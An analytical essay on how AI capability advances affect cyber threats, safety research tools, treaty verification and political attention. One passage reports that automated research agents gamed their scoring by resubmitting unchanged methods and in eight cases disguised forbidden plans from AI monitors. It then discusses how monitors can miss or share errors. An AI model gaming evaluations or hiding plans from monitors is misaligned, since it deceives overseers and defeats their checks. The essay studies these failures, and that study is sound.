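If AI has become this good at attacking software, harm should be rising too. The first step towards that harm, a rise in known software flaws, is easy to see. Security researchers register publicly known flaws in a catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. A separate tracker counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI. Forecasters underestimated this as well. In September, experts projected 96,000 new entries by the end of the year, but both trackers had passed that number with almost seven weeks left.

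Attackers have exploited only a small share of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the flaws published in that period. The figure was still about 1.4 per cent in November. It was 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7 per cent at its peak in late 2023. Garrity concludes that AI's effect on exploitation has been "real but modest" and that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence.

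A flat share can hide a growing problem, though. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of 48,150 flaws, that makes 674, and 1.4 per cent of 100,222 makes 1,403. The number of exploited flaws matters more to victims than the percentage, and three organisations that track it all found an increase:

| Who counted | Result |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495 in the first half of 2026, up 10 per cent on the previous six months |
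| US government catalogue, analysed by Cisco Talos | Additions up 37 per cent in a year |
| Google | 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Cisco Talos, a security research group, reports that the number of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent while the number of known flaws doubled (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's figures amount to a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate of exploitation (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*), but Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google figure of almost 100 per cent. The organisations apply different standards of evidence, so the true rate of growth is unclear. On all but the last of these figures, exploitation has grown much more slowly than the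 number of known flaws.

One explanation is delay, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public. Garrity therefore considers it too early to say whether exploitation will catch up. But he also counted the flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, which allows a fair comparison between years, and found about 200 in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Delay alone does not explain why this count stayed flat while the number of new flaws grew so quickly.

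Another explanation is that criminals already know of all the security flaws they need. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that attackers avoid extra work, and that flaws many years old still let them into plenty of systems. If so, easier access to new flaws changes little until defenders fix the old ones. This is compatible with the findings of Google's researchers, who attributed the growth in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using flaws that were already public, and much less to attacks on unreported flaws.

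The totals may also mislead. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the catalogue would have grown even if researchers had found no more flaws than before. The scoreboard therefore does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. The objection is sound over several years, but it probably cannot explain a doubling in a single year.

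Defenders may also be finding the flaws before attackers do. Researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it, which gives the maker a chance to repair it. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of them allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, so the low rate is not because AI finds only trivial flaws.

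Finally, attackers may not yet have had the best models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI restricts what most customers can do with Astra. Restricted access can only be part of the explanation, though. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) note that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

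Data from 2027 should help to separate these explanations. If the main cause is delay, the exploited share of flaws published in 2026 will rise over time. If it is limited access, attacks should increase after capable open-weight models appear. One such model, GLM-5.3, was released in September 2026, and the exploited share had not changed by mid-November. But that was too early to judge the model's effect, because Garrity found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation.

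None of these counts measures damage. In early 2026 an AI agent run by security researchers found a severe flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its publication, and five more groups did so within a week. A catalogue records all of these attacks as one exploited flaw, so AI could greatly increase the number of victims while the share stayed at 1.4 per cent.

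Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes AI helped to develop the exploit, and it had not seen such a case before. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. A forecaster who judged threats only by the damage done would have missed this one, even though capability, actor, motive and access were all present.

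### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

AI's effect on the offence-defence balance in cybersecurity is hard to predict because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. A model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker, so the balance depends on how quickly the criminal can exploit the flaw and the maker can fix it.

Suppose attackers need 80 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company needs 60 days to install the fix. The company is safe with 20 days to spare. If AI halves both times, the company is still safe, but with only 10 days left. If AI halves only the attackers' time, they can exploit the flaw after 40 days, and the company is exposed for 20 days. Someone who forecasts only how good AI will become at finding flaws cannot tell these cases apart.

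There is some evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after publication. Garrity's median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. The US government's cybersecurity agency now gives federal bodies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. A three-day fix would have been just fast enough to stop the first group of attackers in the BeyondTrust case.

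Defenders also have advantages. Software makers can search their code for flaws before they sell it, and AI companies can give them new models early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Garrity thinks that, for now, wider access to the best models helps defenders more. Hinton reports that Talos expects the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has searched old code. If so, the worst period could be temporary, since software makers would eventually fix most of the flaws that AI can find. But companies keep writing new code, and better models may find flaws in old code that earlier models missed.

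The balance also differs between defenders. A large software company can use AI to check its products every night, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers to release fixes and then find staff to install them. Zero Energy followed many standard security practices, yet both Astra models took it over in every completed run. This is a bad sign for organisations that rely on good design and have nobody watching the network.

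### How to size an adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use this time to strengthen society's defences, because they are unlikely to stop the spread altogether. The open-weight lag gives a first estimate of its length, but a forecaster needs four:

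1. When the capability first appears, and when defenders learn about it.
2. When actors of concern can get it cheaply and without effective safeguards.
3. How long those actors then take to start using it.
4. The lead time of the defence.

The buffer is long enough if the defence is ready before the attacks start. For example, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the cyber lag stays at AISI's four to seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A company that first learned of the problem from AISI's results on 1 December would have three and a half to six and a half months to prepare. It may have less, because GPT-6 Astra, an older model, solved the same network.

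Price is unlikely to extend the buffer by much. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither open-weight model finished the attack, but these prices suggest that attackers will be able to afford many attempts once one can. It is much less certain how soon they will try. The BeyondTrust case suggests that some groups act within days when a flaw is valuable, but if Sanabria is right, many others will not bother until their current methods stop working.

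Defensive lead times vary even more. Installing a fix may take days, while replacing a hospital's outdated machines may take years, so no single buffer suits both. Measurement also takes time. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, about as long as the buffer. If evaluators start building a test only when a capability appears, the capability may have spread by the time the test is ready. They need a forecast so that they can start earlier.

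### Why biological misuse is slower

An AI system that can plan a cyberattack can often carry it out, because the whole attack happens on computers. Biological misuse, by contrast, requires someone to obtain materials and equipment and do laboratory work that takes practice. These steps take time, and falling AI prices do not shorten them much. They also create chances to intervene, since a supplier can refuse an order or a colleague can notice something wrong.

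A model's score on a biology exam is a poor guide to the threat it poses. Uplift studies are a better guide, because they measure how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses, one group using AI models and the internet and the other using only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

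That is only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

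The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much less so about those of late 2026. Laboratory trials take months to run and analyse, and by the time this one appeared, AI companies had already released better models. A cyber range can test a new model within days, but uplift studies in biology will usually describe models at least one generation old, so forecasters have to guess how much the newest ones have changed.

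Defenders may still be unprepared when attackers face a longer delay, because some defences also take longer to put in place. Software makers can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines, but a new vaccine requires trials and factories, and better ventilation means altering buildings. Suppose that a dangerous biological capability takes six months to spread and that laboratory work adds two years before anyone can use it. If a defence takes four years to prepare, governments would have to start work 18 months before the capability appeared to have the defence ready in time.

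## How new capabilities can serve as tools of governance

AI could also shorten the time that governments and companies need to prepare. It might produce better forecasts, find flaws in software before criminals do, carry out safety research, or check whether a country is keeping an agreement. Anyone who expects such a tool can plan for it, for example by leaving room in a treaty for inspections that nobody can carry out yet. But knowing that a tool is coming helps only if three premises hold:

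1. A shortage of skill or labour is what holds the task back.
2. AI will do the task reliably enough.
3. The people who govern will adopt the tool in time.

Capability forecasts address only the second premise. The first does not hold for a task that is waiting for a decision, a budget or someone's permission, because extra labour will not speed it up much.

### AI forecasters

Forecasting is a scarce skill. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on world events, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Prediction markets are quicker to consult but cover few questions. An AI forecaster can answer almost any question straight away.

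The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI forecasters, or bots, with professionals since 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which ten professionals answered 99 of the questions put to 173 bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by taking the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so that no bot could be chosen because of luck on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

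If *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and *p* is the professionals' probability, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b / p).

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table gives an example of what each average score means.

| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome if the professionals gave it 60% |
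|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The gap shrank from about 20 points per question to 0.26 in roughly a year. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the remaining difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The choice of bot still matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The four best individual forecasters were all professionals.

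The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a different test. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous critique by Dominus (2026), objects that part of this test gives forecasters a market price that none of them, superforecasters included, reliably beats. A bot could therefore do well on those questions by copying the price, but most policy questions have no market price.

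Governance questions also take much longer to resolve. A typical Metaculus question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, while a governance researcher might ask whether a licensing rule adopted now would reduce cyberattacks by 2030. Nobody can grade that forecast until 2030, and by then the model that made it will be several generations old. A good record over four months is only weak evidence of skill over four years, because small errors about the pace of change add up.

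The licensing question is also conditional, since it depends on whether the government adopts the rule. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI had probably improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to regulate when attacks are already rising, so a bot might correctly predict more attacks if a rule passes, even though the rule itself reduces them. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

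AI forecasters are weak at predicting AI progress itself. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for most short-term questions, and two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring round resolved "no", but it is poor advice for AI, where human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating progress. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, which it then did.

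Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of human experts, so readers can compare their records over time. Alexander thinks it is hard to persuade politicians to take any forecast seriously. For now, AI forecasters are best suited to watching many short-range indicators at once, such as whether an open-weight model will match a given cyber result within six months. A ministry could ask hundreds of such questions every week and have a person investigate any whose answers suddenly change.

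### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws after six months, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new.

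Anthropic lists its findings in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports on a review of the ledger by VulnCheck. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects. The review itself, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares two dates:

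| Ledger entry | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

In eight weeks Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The rise in duplicates may result from the delay in review, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report the same flaw first.

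The ledger probably undercounts the fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that a separate Anthropic dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched when the ledger listed 202. KIberblick, a German news site, adds in *Glasswing* (2026) that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own products without entering them in the ledger. VulnCheck is also an outspoken critic of the project and sells information about software flaws. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, it would be small compared with the 37,966 findings.

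Much of the delay comes from checking whether a reported flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it and whether anyone has reported it before. The models' own ratings are not accurate enough to replace this step. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or highly severe, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers rating the same findings.

Anthropic responded by offering free, regular scans to projects that sign up. VulnCheck argues that this shifts the work of checking reports to the maintainers. Its example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 published reports from the service, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

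AI can't dependably write the repairs either. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard. The models often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but not others, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small, and better models have appeared since, but maintainers still have good reason to read every AI-written patch.

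Companies that own the code have done much better because the engineers they employ to maintain it are available to act on findings. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

On one academic test, models went from finding less than 20 per cent of software flaws at the start of 2025 to more than 85 per cent in 2026. Someone who had predicted this exactly might still have been wrong to expect much safer open-source software by the end of 2026. AI relieved the shortage of people who could find flaws, but a shortage of people who could check and repair them then delayed fixes.

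### Automated research without reliable judgement

Safety research also depends on scarce specialists, who spend much of their time on trial and error. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over part of this work. It covered ten alignment failures, or ways a model departs from what its developers want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model in training runs of about 30 minutes. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

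Chen and colleagues wanted methods that worked on several tests at once. For each test, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on three to five tests. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 27 per cent. The best methods also reduced the failures on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

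For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the best of about 150 attempts will be partly due to luck. But the agents' low cost matters even if their ideas were no better, because a laboratory can run many agents at once.

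The agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure. Many questions in safety research have no such measure, so a person has to judge which proposals deserve time and money. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so most of the models may have done no better than chance.

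The researchers often disagreed too. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals in pairs. It rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion, and to 77 per cent when they also dropped pairs with similar scores. The final test therefore consists of relatively clear cases, which makes the models' results more worrying.

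*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in AI-written research proposals. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with what human scientists published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which work was AI-written, rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A funder who judged proposals by their polish would choose badly, and asking a model to judge them would not yet help much.

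Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For well-measured failures, progress now seems to be limited by a lack of good tests rather than a lack of human suggestions. More than one test is needed, because methods that the agents tuned on a single test did not carry over to others. A safety institute that expects automated researchers next year should hire people to build those tests now.

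### Checking agreements between states or companies

An agreement on AI development needs inspectors who can compare what a developer declares with what it does. They might have to read millions of lines of code and training records, which is more than any team of people could manage. As Dafoe suggested in 2018, AI could do some of this work.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues included a small-scale version of such an inspection. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. One AI monitor read the code to see whether it broke the rules, for example by training on test questions, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The agent needed new approval for any change. Afterwards, a further monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted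 an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan.

AI can evidently do the reading that monitoring requires, but a treaty partner would also want to know how many violations the monitors missed, which cannot be inferred from a count of confirmed cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A government that had decided to break a treaty would try much harder than those agents did, so its violations could be more difficult to find.

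Access to records is probably a bigger obstacle for AI inspectors than skill. The experimenters controlled every machine, so they could show the monitors everything. A state could open one data centre to inspectors and run a secret project in another, whose records an AI inspector would never receive. Outsiders have similar trouble even with the ledger of software flaws that Anthropic publishes voluntarily. They cannot reconcile its totals with the dashboard or see what the partner companies have fixed.

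Each side would also have to trust the inspecting model. In the experiment, the agents and the monitors that approved their code all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably refuse an inspector trained by an American competitor, and an American laboratory is just as likely to refuse a Chinese one. Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Three monitors that each catch 90 per cent of violations will together miss one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they are copies of the same model and all miss the same violations.

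No one has yet run a demanding trial of AI verification, in which a skilled team tries to hide violations from AI inspectors that have only as much access as a suspicious government would allow. A developer could begin without waiting for diplomats by planting known violations in its own records, letting a competitor's monitor search them and publishing the share that the monitor found. Until such trials succeed, negotiators would be wise to sign only agreements that human inspectors can check, and to treat AI inspection as an extra safeguard.

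### If the threat comes before the tool

The same advance in AI will often produce a threat before it produces a tool for governance, because attackers can tolerate more failures than inspectors or software maintainers can. Institutions also need time to adopt the tool, however good the model is.

A simple formula shows why faster AI may not close this gap. Let *h* be the months of work in a project that only people can do, and *a* the months that AI can take over. If AI does its share *s* times as fast, the lead time is

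L = h + a / s.

Suppose a programme to repair critical software takes 12 months, and people spend nine of them checking reports, agreeing on fixes and installing them. If AI does the other three months' work ten times as fast, the programme still takes 9.3 months. Halving the time people spend would cut it to 7.5 months without any help from AI. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to describe how the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain.

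Defenders had about five months between Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3, yet on 8 September the ledger listed only 202 fixes in open-source software. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could start looking for the remaining flaws, although its arrival did not make them public.

Safety research may face a similar delay. The automated researchers could try hundreds of methods because each attempt took half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Developers can usually get feedback more easily on capabilities than on safety, so safety could improve steadily and still fall further behind capabilities.

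Governments that expect a threat to arrive before the tool that counters it have some ways to manage in the meantime. They can ask developers to restrict access to the dangerous capability for longer, pay people to do the work that AI will eventually do, or disconnect the most vulnerable systems. These measures are all expensive or temporary, so they make more sense if a forecaster can say roughly how long the wait will be. A hospital could perhaps keep a security team on duty every night for six months, but it might not be able to afford one for five years.

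The best way to put a tool to use sooner is usually to start the work that people must do early. If a government had expected in 2025 that AI would find thousands of software flaws, it could have trained reviewers and paid the maintainers of the most widely used projects before the reports arrived. At the pace Anthropic reported, doubling the number of reviewers would cut the time to clear the backlog from nearly two years to about one. The spending would have been useful even if the models had come late, because maintainers were already short of help.

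Tests need a similar head start, which forecasts can help provide. Agents cannot reduce a failure that nobody has learned to measure, so Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI systems will show. Researchers could train it on past generations, using only what was known at the time. If it predicted well, they could build tests before the failures appeared. Early access would also help. Inspectors and maintainers who try a model before its release can find out which parts of their work it does badly and hire people for those parts.

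## How advances change who pays attention to AI

Governments will train reviewers or pay for tests ahead of time only if someone in government already cares about the problem. Ministers have many other demands on their time and money, but a striking AI advance can make AI a higher priority for them for a few weeks or months.

People often use "interest in AI" to mean attention, concern or action, but these are different. A minister pays attention to a new model when she asks for a briefing on it, is concerned if she thinks it could do harm, and acts when she signs an order or moves money. Each can occur without the others. Many people tell pollsters that AI worries them but vote on other issues, such as housing prices, and a parliament can debate AI for a year without passing a law.

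### How to measure attention, concern and action

Researchers count how often politicians discuss AI to measure attention, run polls to measure concern, and track laws and spending to measure action. Most of the figures below come from two publications by Stanford University's HAI institute, the *AI Index Report 2026* and *Policy and Governance*. The count of parliaments comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, and the poll is from the Pew Research Center.

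| | Measure | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023, 1,889 in 2024 |
| Attention | Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |
| Attention | Countries whose parliaments have done something about AI, including inquiries and working groups | 68 by May 2026 |
| Concern | Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 50% in June 2025 |
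| Action | AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020, 150 in 2025 |
| Action | AI laws passed by G20 countries | None in 2016, 11 in 2025 |
| Action | US government contracts and grants for AI | $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024 |

These measures are crude. The count of mentions does not distinguish politicians who praise AI from those who want to ban it, and 1,889 mentions is only about 25 per legislature. The count of state laws includes only those whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and a large law with several AI provisions counts once. The number of witnesses does not show whom they represent. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 per cent in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, so part of the growth is companies explaining their own products to Congress.

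Only the Inter-Parliamentary Union's count covers any time after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it ends in May. For most of 2026, the evidence consists of government actions and their dates.

### Three theories of political attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to explain why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who review later research on the theory, describe three separate streams of activity. The problem stream contains the conditions people want the government to fix, the policy stream contains the proposals specialists are working on, and the politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three come together, they open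 a policy window, a limited period in which a government can adopt a proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone uses them, because attention moves to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch. Specialists therefore need a solution ready beforehand.

Thomas Birkland studied how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect politics. He calls them potential focusing events. They are sudden and rare, they cause harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and they affect a particular place or group. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so an industry has no time to suppress the news. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad because it included, for example, a policymaker's personal experience. Under Kingdon's definition, a senator being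 startled by a chatbot would count. Birkland also thinks that events matter partly because they give advocates better arguments for changes they already wanted.

Downs (1972) wrote in *Up and Down with Ecology* that American attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem remains serious. He described a five-stage cycle: a problem exists but only specialists care; the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution; people realise what a solution would cost; interest gradually declines; and the issue enters a long period of neglect with occasional revivals. Attention stays above its original level, because the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive.

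*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that organisational activity on an issue in American government peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. If AI follows the same pattern, a proposal that takes two years to write will often be ready only after interest has fallen.

| Theory | What it predicts after a striking AI advance | What would count against it |
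|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | Governments adopt proposals that already exist, if politicians are willing | A major new policy that nobody had worked on before |
| Birkland | Advances that do harm or reveal possible harm get the strongest reactions | Equally strong reactions to harmless advances |
| Downs | Alarm fades once people see the costs, whether or not the problem remains | Attention that stays at its peak for years |

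### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced about 1 trillion won, then roughly $860 million, for AI research over five years. A programme of that size takes more than two days to design, so officials must have had much of it ready, as Kingdon would predict. The reaction fits Birkland less well, because AlphaGo had hurt no one and instead showed that South Korea might fall behind.

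China's reaction was larger, but its cause is harder to establish. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, in May 2017. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo had been China's "Sputnik moment".

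China would probably have had some national AI plan without AlphaGo. The State Council had already made AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match against Lee Sedol. Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, too soon after the match to be entirely a response to it. In October 2016 the White House published its own reports on AI, which gave Beijing another reason to hurry. AlphaGo may well have made the national plan more ambitious and easier to sell to officials who had never thought about AI.

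The plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, so Chinese officials had to keep working on AI long after the excitement about Go had passed. Such targets are the kind of residue that Downs described, and they can last for more than a decade when a ministry is responsible for them.

### ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was only modestly better than those software developers could already pay to use. The main change was that anyone could now talk to one for free. Public attention grew after the technology was released at low cost, rather than when it first worked in a laboratory.

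Every measure that covers the period shows the reaction. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 to 131 in a year, and the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about it rose by 14 percentage points in eight months. Besides ChatGPT, the causes included OpenAI's release of the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023 and the public letters about the dangers of AI that many prominent researchers and executives signed that spring.

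*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on a forum for people interested in AI risk, concedes that many people who had worried about AI for years predicted its progress but did not expect the public to notice. They had imagined that something like ChatGPT could exist without alarming anyone new. According to the post, it became much easier to ask governments for significant policies after ChatGPT. The post also expresses regret that people had not started sooner on a system for acting on the results of safety tests.

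How long the reaction lasted depended on its legal form. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it still tests new models. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the final text. Stanford HAI notes that these rules took effect in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch prompted them.

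The European case supports Kingdon. The EU could respond with a law because it already had a draft, whereas Congress started with hearings and still had no comprehensive AI law at the end of 2025. The witness figures also look like Downs's cycle, with attention remaining well above its earlier level. There were 102 witnesses in 2025, fewer than in 2023 but more than five times as many as in 2022.

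### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 surprised people because a Chinese company had built it, apparently at low cost, despite American export controls on advanced chips. Its abilities were not new, since it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which customers had been able to try since September 2024.

Investors reacted first to DeepSeek's R1 model. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app within days, and Taiwan, Australia and parts of the South Korean government restricted it on official devices.

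The alarm over DeepSeek's R1 helped push American policy towards competition, whereas the alarm over ChatGPT had mostly led to calls for caution. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. In July the White House published an action plan for AI innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Trump had begun to dismantle Biden's policy on the day R1 came out, so DeepSeek did not cause this change. But R1 gave people who already opposed regulation the new argument that rules would let China win. This is close to what Birkland says focusing events do.

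The financial alarm was short, and Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer. The restrictions on official devices were easy to maintain and affected few voters, so there was little pressure to lift them.

### Claude Mythos and the government reactions of 2026

Governments reacted faster to Claude Mythos Preview and its cyber abilities than they had to ChatGPT, though most of the reactions had little legal force.

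| Date in 2026 | Reaction | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warn the heads of large banks | None |
| 21 May | President Trump puts off signing an order on the screening of new models | None |
| 2 June | Trump signs a narrower order | Voluntary for developers |
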